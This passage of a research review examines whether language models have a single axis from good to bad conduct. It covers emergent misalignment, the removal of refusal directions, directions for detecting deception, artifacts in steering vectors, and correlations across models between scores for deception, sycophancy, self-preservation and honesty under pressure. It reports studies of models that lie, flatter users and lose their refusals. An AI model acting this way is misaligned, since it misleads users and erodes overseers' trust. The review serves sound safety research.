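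*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on insecure code, toxic answers, and refusals of the same toxic requests. Insecure code agreed most with toxic answers and was most opposed to refusals along the same direction. This would fit a single axis with misalignment at one end and refusal at the other.

But the paper obtained its directions by singular value decomposition, which doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive, so v and −v are equally valid results. Unless the analysis fixed the signs in some other way, the directions could be "opposed" only because the signs are arbitrary. The direction could also represent complying versus declining, since the toxic answers and the refusals were responses to the same questions.

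### Models that do not refuse

Behavior is better evidence than these cosines about whether a model's good character depends on its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B's answers with and without the direction on a random sample of harmless prompts and found them nearly indistinguishable. In the largest model from each of five families, removing the direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where declining to agree may count as the truthful answer. The team did not ask the kind of open-ended questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

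Removing refusal can change other dispositions. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models predict each week whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. The ordinary models never refused this task. Copies without the refusal direction predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in a Gemma 4 model and 7.4 in a Qwen3 model. Both copies used fewer words of doubt, but stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Fafuła did not measure whether this greater optimism came with more malice.

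Training a model to stop refusing in one area can also make it refuse less in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop giving their usual refusals, without showing them any harmful answers. After this training on general safety prompts, Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity prompts and from 96.5% to 39.5% on prompts about bias. Training on cybersecurity prompts had narrower effects.

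Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. A model that helps with any request would not necessarily recommend bank robbery to someone who asks how to make money quickly. We would also expect the spread if models refuse many kinds of harmful requests through one shared mechanism, as Zhao and colleagues propose.

In the best test, Wang and colleagues used versions of OpenAI models without safety training. For GPT-4o, the developers had removed safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. This version misbehaved only in a few narrow areas at first, but after fine-tuning on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o did. So safety training neither caused emergent misalignment nor protected against it.

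Reinforcement learning gave a different result. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, a version trained without safety data became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. They suggest that a model's initial behavior matters more in reinforcement learning, where it learns from its own answers, than in fine-tuning on answers written in advance. For example, if one version gives a malicious answer once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 50, then over 10,000 attempts each, training can reinforce 10 malicious answers from the first and 200 from the second.

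This suggests that safety training makes bad behavior less likely to start, but doesn't by itself give the model a good character that resists harmful examples. Refusal may not be the part of safety training that protects the model, because removing safety data removes more than refusals, and the o3-mini version trained without that data still refused in some areas. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues tested each model at the latest point in training before it became too incoherent, and the two versions may have received different amounts of training.

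GPT-4o without safety training shows that a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly malicious. The Qwen model that Rao and colleagues trained on risky financial advice is closer to the reverse, since a benchmark of only openly harmful requests would have largely missed its misalignment. Refusal and good conduct can still improve together, as in the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues.

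## How the method can create a single axis that is not there

If the answers used to extract directions for malice, sycophancy and deception all differ from the harmless answers in some shared way unrelated to badness, the resulting vectors will point in similar directions, even in a model that represents the three traits separately.

### Shared instructions

Suppose a researcher prompts a model with "be a bad assistant who flatters the user" and "be a bad assistant who lies", and compares each set of answers with the model's ordinary ones. Each trait vector then contains a part s from the words "bad assistant" and a part from the trait itself:

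a = s + u and b = s + w

If the three parts are perpendicular, u and w have length 1, and s has length k, then

cos(a, b) = k² / (k² + 1)

With k = 1 the cosine is 0.5, and with k = 2 it is 4/5 = 0.8. For five such vectors, the first principal component (computed without subtracting their average) would account for 60% of the total sum of squares when k = 1 and 84% when k = 2, even though the traits have nothing in common.

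Words that appear on both sides of a contrast mostly cancel. Ghasemi and colleagues began both their deceptive and their honest prompts with "Your goal is to be", so that phrase should contribute little. But their descriptions of deception and dishonesty may still overlap. The cosine between the deception and dishonesty vectors is 0.76, which requires a shared component only about 1.8 times as long as each vector's separate component.

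An instruction in the prompt can also make a vector look more reliable than it is. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extracted vectors for 36 behaviors from Llama 2 7B. When the prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, a vector from only 10 pairs of prompts usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs. When the prompts only had a matching or non-matching answer appended, most behaviors needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. But the vectors from instructions were not clearly better at steering the model. They may be more consistent partly because the same instruction adds the same vector to every pair.

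Researchers can check for this by removing the instruction and having the model reread the answers it produced. They can also use the same template for harmless traits. If "be a bad assistant who talks like a pirate" gives a vector as close to the malice vector as the sycophancy vector is, the instruction is probably responsible for the similarity.

### Labels and wording mistaken for traits

A contrast can also capture which answer a model gives instead of why. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, had Llama 3.2 1B judge whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model always answered "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. They built a steering vector from the difference between its successes and its failures. Applying the vector only to the types of question the model had been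 failing raised accuracy to 100%, as if the vector had repaired the model's reasoning.

But all the successes were entailments and all the failures were contradictions, so the vector could simply represent the label. Yuan and Vlachos therefore applied the vector to questions the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, because the model labelled 298 of 500 entailments as contradictions. Steering only at the token where the model writes its label worked as well as before, while steering only during its written reasoning had no effect.

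The evidence that this vector overrides the label is strong at the steering strength they chose but less clear at lower strengths. They write that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the entailments, although their results show 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at three lower strengths.

Studies of bad traits could make the same mistake. If every sycophantic answer agrees with the user and every harmful answer complies with a request, while the honest and harmless answers disagree or refuse, the vectors for both traits will contain a direction for saying yes. Researchers can detect this by testing cases where the model can agree without showing the bad trait, such as when the user's opinion is correct.

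Wording has already misled work on deception. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play deceptive and honest roles and took the difference between the average activations in the two roles. They tested the resulting directions on a benchmark that includes models denying that they know the answers to hazardous questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset were denials of knowledge. A rule that flags every denial therefore ranks a lie above an honest answer about 92% of the time (counting ties as half) without using activations.

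They then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At Llama's middle layer, none of the role-based directions separated the lies from the honest replies better than random directions can. The three main ones also failed in Qwen and were borderline in Gemma, though one succeeded in Mistral. So in this dataset, the directions mostly detected the wording of a denial. They may still detect something about deception elsewhere, since in three of the four models one of them ranked lies across the whole benchmark better than classifiers trained on a single dataset.

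The team also built a direction for knowledge by adding the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third. But a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so using identical replies did not remove the differences between the questions.

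### Different vectors with the same effect

As Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors showed, vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push v, the scores of the possible next tokens change by about Jv, where the matrix J describes how each score responds to each dimension of the activation. If some direction n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

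J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Any amount of n can therefore be part of a steering vector without changing what the vector does. This can create a false common direction. Suppose that the output depends only on the first two of three numbers, and compare these vectors:

a = (1, 0, 5) and b = (0, 1, 5)

The two vectors have a cosine of 25/26, or about 0.96, but they change separate parts of the output. Their effects, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. Comparing how the vectors change the output, or at least a later layer, would reveal this difference.

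Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For each trait, they compared a mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the measured traits in the steered answers differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

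The experiment is weaker support than the algebra because two vectors that both do very little would also look equivalent, which is possible when they point in nearly opposite directions. Another test added a perpendicular vector to the original one. This addition changed the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, but the classifiers that scored the traits apparently did not detect most of the change.

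### Prompt templates

Vectors for the same behavior can differ almost as much as vectors for unrelated behaviors. Braun compared vectors from seven prompt formats that differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or an appended answer. The cosines between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Each format steered the model in the intended direction on average, and none was consistently best. Behaviors that were easy to steer with one format also tended to be easy to steer with the others.

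Part of the disagreement comes from where Braun read the activations. Some formats used the token just before the answer and others used the answer token itself, and a model computes different things at those points. But the cosines ranged from 0.25 to 0.86 even among formats that used the answer token.

A single cosine between two traits is hard to interpret because it may partly reflect a shared template. Suppose malice and sycophancy vectors from one template have a cosine of 0.5, while two malice vectors from different templates have a cosine of 0.2. The template would then seem to contribute more to the vectors than the trait does. Researchers need both figures, as well as a comparison of the two traits across different templates.

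### Judges whose scores spill over

A judge that rates one quality of an answer poorly may mark down its other qualities as a result, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this effect by having 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays on five skills. After he accounted for the quality of the essays and the severity of the judges, the scores for different skills still correlated at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

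If the scores for five unrelated faults correlated at 0.26 for this reason alone, their first principal component would explain about 41% of the variance instead of 20%. At a correlation of 0.49, it would explain about 59%. Essays are very different from malicious answers, so these figures only illustrate how much a judge could affect the result.

In a test with six cheaper judges, scoring each skill in a separate call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls for its main results. Checking the scores against human ratings might not reveal the halo effect, because Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it was larger in the models than in trained human raters.

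Scoring each trait in a separate call can't help if the judge misunderstands the trait. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes earlier findings that models often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. Adding an insult to an honest answer and checking whether its deception score rises would test this directly.

Judges also affect the vectors by filtering the answers used to compute them. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, keeps only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. If the judge gives rude lies higher deception scores than polite ones, the filter will keep more of the rude lies, and the deception vector will partly represent rudeness.

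Some judges score only one overall quality. Li and colleagues asked theirs to rate how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" an answer was with a single number, so the score can't show whether deception and harmfulness rise separately.

### Common offsets and general damage

Activations can have a large average that changes little with what the model is doing. If this average has length 10 and two traits each add a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the average and to each other, the cosine between the raw activations is 100/101 = 0.99. Lu and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average over all roles before computing principal components. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) did the same.

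Mean-difference vectors remove the offset automatically, but they can introduce another common part. Suppose a researcher compares malicious answers and sycophantic answers with the same set of harmless ones. If p and q are the averages for the two traits and n is the harmless average, the vectors are p − n and q − n. Even if p, q and n are perpendicular and equally long once we remove the offset, the cosine is

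(p − n)·(q − n) / (|p − n| |q − n|) = |n|² / (2|n|²) = 0.5

So any peculiarity of the harmless answers, such as their length, becomes part of both vectors. Using separate harmless answers for each trait would reduce the problem, provided the sets don't share peculiarities.

Strong steering can also damage a model in a way that looks like bad character. A confused model may state falsehoods, give dangerous advice and agree with whatever the user says. Researchers usually discard incoherent answers, but this doesn't remove all the answers affected by the damage. The coherence judge that Li and colleagues used could give a completely wrong answer the top score, so a model could lose knowledge and still pass.

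Steering in both directions helps to separate damage from a real trait. If f(α) is the change in a fault at strength α, then

directional effect = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

general effect = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2

If steering one way raises false answers by 12 percentage points and steering the other way raises them by 8, the directional effect is 2 points and the general effect is 10, so most of the change is probably damage. The test needs a model that already misbehaves fairly often, because a rate of misbehavior that starts near 0% can't fall much.

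### How a real axis can disappear

Noise in the estimated vectors can hide a direction they share. Suppose the true vectors for malice and deception have a cosine of 0.6, but unrelated noise gives each estimated vector a cosine of only 0.7 with its true vector. We would then expect to measure a cosine of about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.29 between the estimates. The low cosines between trait vectors in earlier sections may therefore understate how much the traits have in common, particularly when the vectors come from few examples.

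Removing what the vectors share can be worse. If researchers extract vectors for five vices and subtract the average of the five, they remove the direction that all five share. If the vectors are equally long and have equal pairwise cosines, those cosines always become −1/4 after the subtraction, whether they were 0.1 or 0.9 before. Subtracting an average over a wide mixture of good, bad and neutral roles, as Lu and colleagues did, is much safer. Whitening has a related risk because it shrinks the directions along which activations vary most, and a real good-versus-bad axis could be one of them.

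*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that forcing the vectors for different personality traits to be perpendicular made steering substantially less effective, so its method separates only pairs with cosines above 0.5. This is a reason not to treat all overlap as contamination, since some of it can be useful to the model. It is not evidence of a moral axis, because the overlap that was removed could have been a style that the traits really share.

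Pooling data from different subjects can also hide a relationship. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measured 20 sets of training data, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness, along a dishonesty direction in Qwen2.5 7B. Within each subject, data that were more wrong lay farther toward dishonesty, with a median rank correlation of 0.80. But the subjects started at different points, and even the most wrong sports data stayed on the honest side of zero. Across all 20 sets, the correlation between dishonesty and the misalignment of the trained models was only 0.05. The first correlation is with wrongness and the second is with misalignment, so the different starting points may not explain the whole gap.

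### Controls in the main studies

The main studies each guard against some of these problems, but none guards against all of them.

| Study | Controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Training on correct data, a limit on incoherence, manual checks of answers, cosines compared with those of random latents | The same questions for choosing and measuring latents; one overall score for choosing them |
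| Li and colleagues | The same content as advice and as code, a separate coherence score, 200 answers scored by hand | No random direction in the ablation test; one score for all faults |
| Lu and colleagues | The same questions for every role, average role subtracted, first component compared with a direct contrast | Answers differ in style as well as character; one list of roles |
| Ghasemi and colleagues | Opposite instructions for each trait, harmless traits included | Cosines averaged over all layers |
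| Drake and Eberstadt | Repeated training runs, whitening, random directions of equal length | One family of models |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Identical replies, random directions, randomly chosen roles | Lies and honest denials answer different questions |

Al Zami and colleagues added ten roles about knowing and denying to an existing set of deceptive and honest ones, and used randomly chosen roles as a control. In Llama, the direction from the expanded set detected lies better than directions from randomly chosen roles did. But its improvement over the original direction was no larger than adding random roles could produce.

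They also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to lie, and ran the same conversations through the original model. If a direction also separates lies from honest answers in the original model's activations, it reflects the text rather than anything specific to the model that lied. Studies of emergent misalignment could use the same check.

### A study that could tell them apart

A better study would extract vectors for several vices, such as malice, sycophancy, deception and laziness, and for harmless traits that are just as unlike the default assistant, such as talking like a pirate. Each trait would need its own set of neutral answers and at least two differently worded templates that avoid general words such as "bad". The researchers would then run all the answers back through the model without the instructions, and match the answers for length and tone as far as possible.

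For traits A and B and templates 1 and 2, the researchers would calculate

corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₂) / √(cos(A₁, A₂) × cos(B₁, B₂))

The numerator of the corrected cosine compares different traits from different templates, so a template can't create the agreement. The denominator corrects for noise and template-specific effects. If vectors for the same trait have a cosine of 0.5 across templates and vectors for two vices have a cosine of 0.3, the corrected cosine is 0.6. If the harmless traits reach only 0.1 with each other and with the vices, the vices share something that distance from the assistant alone doesn't explain. If the vices have a cosine of 0.3 within a template but 0.02 across templates, the template probably causes their similarity.

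The study would also need to test behavior. The researchers would build a common direction from all the vices except one, steer the model toward and away from it, and measure the vice they left out. They would repeat this for each vice in several families of models, since misalignment directions have often failed to transfer. For comparison, they would steer with random vectors and with a common direction from the harmless traits, all of equal length. A judge would score one vice per call, and they would set the steering strengths in advance, using separate questions.

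If the axis is real, steering one way along the common direction should increase the omitted fault and steering the other way should reduce it, with little loss of general ability. If the common direction is an artifact, steering along it should barely change the omitted fault, or should change it about as much as steering with the comparison vectors does.

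## Correlations between alignment scores across models

If a single axis governed how models behave, a model that lies more than other models should also flatter users more and help more readily with crimes. Three studies from 2026 looked for this pattern in test scores across models and found average correlations of 0.54, 0.107 and about zero.

### From a strong common factor to none

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found the strongest common factor. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, often with a simulated user who presses harder at each turn. In one scenario, the user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer, and cites past fundraising success when the model objects. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

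The average correlation between two behaviors was 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would explain more than about 14% of the variance only one time in 20. A behavior's correlation with the first component, called its loading, was 0.955 for deception, 0.885 for sycophancy and 0.663 for harmful content. Sycophancy and deception are therefore much more closely related here than their trait vectors are inside models.

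Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.113. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. Under their scoring rules it would mean the reverse, because a model scores 5 for supporting a switch that can turn it off. Neither reading has much support, because the component explains only about 1% of the variation in self-preservation scores. With 24 models, even the strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and another behavior, −0.26, could easily be due to chance.

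Jagadeesh and colleagues found a much weaker pattern in 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations from many teams. The average rank correlation was 0.107. When they shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, the average fell between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of shuffles, so the correlation is low but not due to chance. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% after shuffling.

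They also computed the component from 32 evaluations and used it to predict the remaining one. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.288 on average, so a model's general standing poorly predicts its score on a new evaluation. Some evaluations correlated much more strongly with each other. OpenAI's measure of beneficial traits correlated at 0.84 with a deception benchmark and 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy, but at only 0.25 with the average evaluation. This looks more like a cluster around honesty and careful judgment than a factor behind every kind of good behavior.

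Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools, to see whether a developer choosing a model could use one safety score in place of another. R-Judge tests whether a model recognizes unsafe actions in records of what agents did. InjecAgent tests whether it resists instructions hidden in the output of its tools, and AgentHarm tests whether it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. R-Judge scores correlated at 0.30 with InjecAgent scores and 0.02 with AgentHarm scores, while InjecAgent and AgentHarm scores correlated at −0.33, so the average of the three correlations was close to zero.

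Even so, their first principal component explained 48.7% of the variance. Only three of the five variables were safety scores, and the other two, MMLU and GPQA, were tests of academic knowledge. If those two correlated at 0.8 and nothing else correlated, the first component would still explain 1.8/5 = 36%. AgentHarm's loading on the component also had the opposite sign from those of the other four variables. When the team used ranks instead of raw scores, the share fell to 40.8%, which random data can match. They declined to infer a safety factor.

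The audit also shows that correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64, which would suggest that models better at recognizing harmless actions were more willing to do harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 give a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Individual correlations across OpenAI's 13 models need similar caution, although an average over 528 pairs is more stable.

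| | Petrova and Burden | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Wang, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 24 from nine developers | 13 from OpenAI | 18 from eight developers |
| Measures | 37 behaviors in one benchmark | 33 separate evaluations | Three safety and two knowledge tests |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.107 | About 0 among the safety tests |
| First component | 60.2% | 28.2% | 48.7%, or 40.8% with ranks |
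| First component in random data | Up to about 14% | 15.3% to 20.8% | Up to about 44% |

### Why the results differ

The behaviors that Petrova and Burden test overlap. They include deception, strategic deception and resistance to deception, as well as both privacy and privacy protection. Many of the scenarios also involve a user repeatedly pressuring the model to give in. A model that resists this pressure will do well on a large part of the benchmark, whatever the subject.

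*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also analyzed a single benchmark and found a similarly dominant factor. In answers to harmful requests in several languages, the first component was 7.4 times as large as the next, compared with 7.7 times for Petrova and Burden. By contrast, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks with different origins and found that many pairs barely correlated. The clear exception was three jailbreak tests, which all use the same collection of harmful requests.

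Separate benchmarks can also hide a real connection between faults, because each score partly reflects the quirks of its benchmark. Among OpenAI's models, even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other. If two tests of the same fault typically correlate at 0.4, we should expect tests of two different faults to correlate at no more than 0.4, even if the faults themselves were perfectly correlated. The observed 0.107 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.107/0.4, or about 0.27.

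The judge may have raised the correlations between behaviors in Petrova and Burden's results by favoring some models' general manner in all their conversations. This would differ from the usual halo effect, because each conversation tests one behavior, so a lie in one conversation can't lower the sycophancy score in another. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human scores on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with those of two other LLM judges on about 450. But the humans and the judge often gave different reasons for their scores, and their agreement on which specific failures had occurred was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. If the scores partly reflect an overall impression, the behaviors will look more closely related than they are. Having one judge score half of the behaviors and another judge score the other half would help measure this effect.

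The agent benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since some of what they measure is ability rather than disposition. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The safest model on AgentHarm was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which also called 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. R-Judge tests whether a model can recognize danger, which a malicious model might do very well. The near-zero average is therefore weak evidence against a common factor in how models choose to behave.

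The audit found much better agreement between tests of the same kind of conduct. After adjustment for academic knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with scores on a jailbreak test, which also measures compliance with harmful requests. They correlated at only 0.13 with scores on a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional company scenarios. Both figures are uncertain because the audit covered few models, but they suggest a narrower factor for compliance with harmful requests.

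Differences between developers probably matter most. Anthropic's three models are among Petrova and Burden's top four, and Mistral's three are the bottom three. The developer accounts for about 85% of the variance in the published overall scores, compared with about 35% for random groups of the same sizes. The 24 models are therefore closer to nine independent observations than to 24. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could come from developers applying similar training to every behavior.

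Looking at one developer removes most of the variation between models. To see how much this could matter, suppose each behavior's variance has a part F from a common factor and a part S of its own. The correlation between two behaviors is then

r = F / (F + S)

With F = 0.54 and S = 0.46, r is 0.54. If OpenAI's models are spread only a third as widely along the same factor, F falls to 0.54/9 = 0.06 and r falls to 0.06/0.52, or about 0.12, close to the 0.107 that Jagadeesh and colleagues found. A third is a guess, but not an extreme one, because the two GPT-5 models in Petrova and Burden's set scored 4.28 and 4.53, a gap one seventh as wide as the full range. The calculation also assumes that S stays the same within one company. Both studies could therefore be right about the same factor, with one measuring it across the industry and the other across a narrow part of it.

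Ceiling effects also weaken correlations, because when almost every model scores close to 5 on a behavior, little variation remains to correlate with anything. Evaluation awareness has a loading of 0.365, and its scores differ by at most 0.60 points between models, while strategic deception has a loading of 0.963 and a difference of 3.68 points. Accepting valid corrections has a loading of only 0.468, but its scores differ by just 0.72 points, so the low loading is poor evidence that it is a separate trait. Resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply, is a better candidate for a separate trait because its loading is only 0.493 even though its scores differ by 2.96 points.

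There are more behaviors than models, which rules out some standard checks and makes individual loadings unreliable. A different set of 24 models could easily produce a different order of loadings. But having so few models can't by itself produce a first component that explains 60% of the variance, since in random data with the same shape the first component rarely explains more than 14%.

### Capability as a common cause

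More capable models may do better on alignment tests because they understand the tests better. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility for many safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was the first principal component of the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score meant a safer model.

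| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attacks on safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical and power-seeking acts in text games | −0.50 |
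| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The paper concluded that around half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. WMDP scores fall almost automatically as capability rises, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge as a failure. The declines on sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI are more interesting because these benchmarks test conduct. In that generation, more capable models knew more about ethics but also flattered users more.

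If capability were the only thing two benchmarks had in common, their correlation would be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA would correlate at 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66, while TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test would correlate at 0.81 × (−0.67) = −0.54. So capability can make two good behaviors look connected or opposed, and controlling for it can raise or lower their correlation.

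For 19 of Petrova and Burden's models, the general factor correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. They did not recompute the correlations between behaviors with capability removed, but we can estimate the result. If r is the correlation between two behaviors and c is each one's correlation with capability, the correlation that remains is

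r' = (r − c²) / (1 − c²)

A first component that explains 60.2% of the variance implies a typical loading of √0.602, or about 0.78. If capability is related to behaviors only through the factor, then c = 0.78 × 0.72 = 0.56, and

r' = (0.54 − 0.56²) / (1 − 0.56²) ≈ 0.33

The estimate assumes that all 37 behaviors are equally correlated, that the relationships are linear, that the 0.72 correlation holds for all 24 models, and that the index measures capability without error. With equal correlations of 0.33, the first component would still explain about 35% of the variance, well above chance. The 0.72 is the weakest input because, with only 19 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.88. The remaining correlation could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to about 0.1.

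Controlling for capability can also remove too much. Companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford the most safety training, so capability is partly a proxy for safety effort. If that effort improves a model's character as a whole, controlling for capability removes some of the factor we are looking for.

Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted directly for performance on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, and the average correlation between predicted and actual scores fell from 0.288 to 0.165, though both remained above chance. The first component's share changed little, from 28.2% to 28.8%. A principal component reflects negative correlations as much as positive ones, so its share can stay the same while good behaviors become less correlated on average. The average correlation is therefore the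 better measure of whether models are good or bad across all behaviors.

Later studies have not confirmed a stable link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a public ranking based on users' votes. Wang, Han and colleagues found that academic knowledge correlated at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in 21 models, but at −0.16 in an expanded set of 40. The correlation between academic knowledge and resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 in a similar expansion, but neither change was clearly larger than chance could explain.

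The correlation between capability and resisting sycophancy may have changed sign. It was −0.67 in *Safetywashing*, while Petrova and Burden's figures imply about 0.885 × 0.72 = 0.64 if capability works only through their factor. Their test uses long arguments with a user instead of short questions, so part of the difference may come from the test rather than the models. But developers have had two more years to train against sycophancy.

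### Honesty under pressure

Honesty is easy to confuse with capability, because a model that knows more makes fewer false statements. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated the two by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model believed. They established the belief by asking about a fact several times in neutral terms, then gave the model a reason to say something else, such as a job writing publicity for a company. Rates of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

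Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (rank correlation 0.87) and lower on honesty (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the honesty result, because it counts every answer that isn't a lie as honest, including evasions and cases in which the model has no consistent belief. Smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, so they have fewer opportunities to lie.

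In a later set of models, the relationship seems to have reversed. *smarter models lie less*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared MASK scores with three capability tests, using 24 to 28 models for each. Not lying correlated at 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, and at 0.47 with LiveBench, a broad set of tasks. The correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, was 0.15 and could be chance. Capability scores and training compute are different measures, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Lying has also persisted despite gains in capability. In Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only four models scored above 80 on MASK and 30% scored below 50.

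The link between honesty and capability can change sign, so it is unlikely to come from intelligence alone. It more plausibly reflects what developers were training for at the time. Still, honesty seems to be a fairly stable disposition of each model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also had models choose between hypothetical outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models whose choices placed more value on honesty lied less, with a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger.

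### A factor between models and an axis inside one

Even a perfect correlation across models would not show that any single model has a good-versus-bad axis, because a correlation between individuals can have the opposite sign from the relationship within each one. Faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will make more.

The same can happen with models. Suppose a careful developer's three models score (4.2, 4.8), (4.5, 4.5) and (4.8, 4.2) for honesty and for refusing harmful requests, while a careless developer's score (2.2, 2.8), (2.5, 2.5) and (2.8, 2.2). The two scores correlate at +0.89 across all six models. Within each developer's models the correlation is −1, so each gain in honesty comes with an equal loss in refusing harmful requests. A factor analysis of the six models would find one large factor, but a developer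 who relied on it and trained one behavior to improve the other would not get the improvement they expected.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tested ten models in ten languages, found a correlation that disappears in this way. Across the 100 model-language pairs, general knowledge correlated at −0.47 with the success rate of attacks, which suggested that knowing more made models safer. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. A model was no safer in languages where it knew more than those averages predicted.

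This gap undermines some conclusions about what happens inside models. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* infers from the single large factor in its refusal data that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. That may be true, but the same factor would appear without a shared mechanism if developers trained models against all these harms together.

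Weak correlations between scores also don't rule out a strong axis inside each model. If developers had trained all their models to about the same point on that axis, the scores might barely correlate, because the remaining variation would come from differences between tests and minor quirks of each model. The weak correlations among OpenAI's models are therefore evidence against a large general factor in how those models currently differ, but much weaker evidence against an axis that bad training data could move any one of them along.

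To connect the two levels, researchers could train one model on a single behavior, score it repeatedly on many others during training, and correlate the changes. Jagadeesh and colleagues' health-only training is closer to this test than their comparison of 13 finished models.

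## What personality questionnaires given to models show

Many researchers have given models the personality questionnaires that psychologists often use on people, in which respondents rate how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them. These questionnaires are easier to run than the behavioral tests in the previous section. If models' dispositions lay mainly along one good-versus-bad axis, their answers about kindness, honesty and manipulation should be correlated.

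### The Big Five, the dark triad and their general factors

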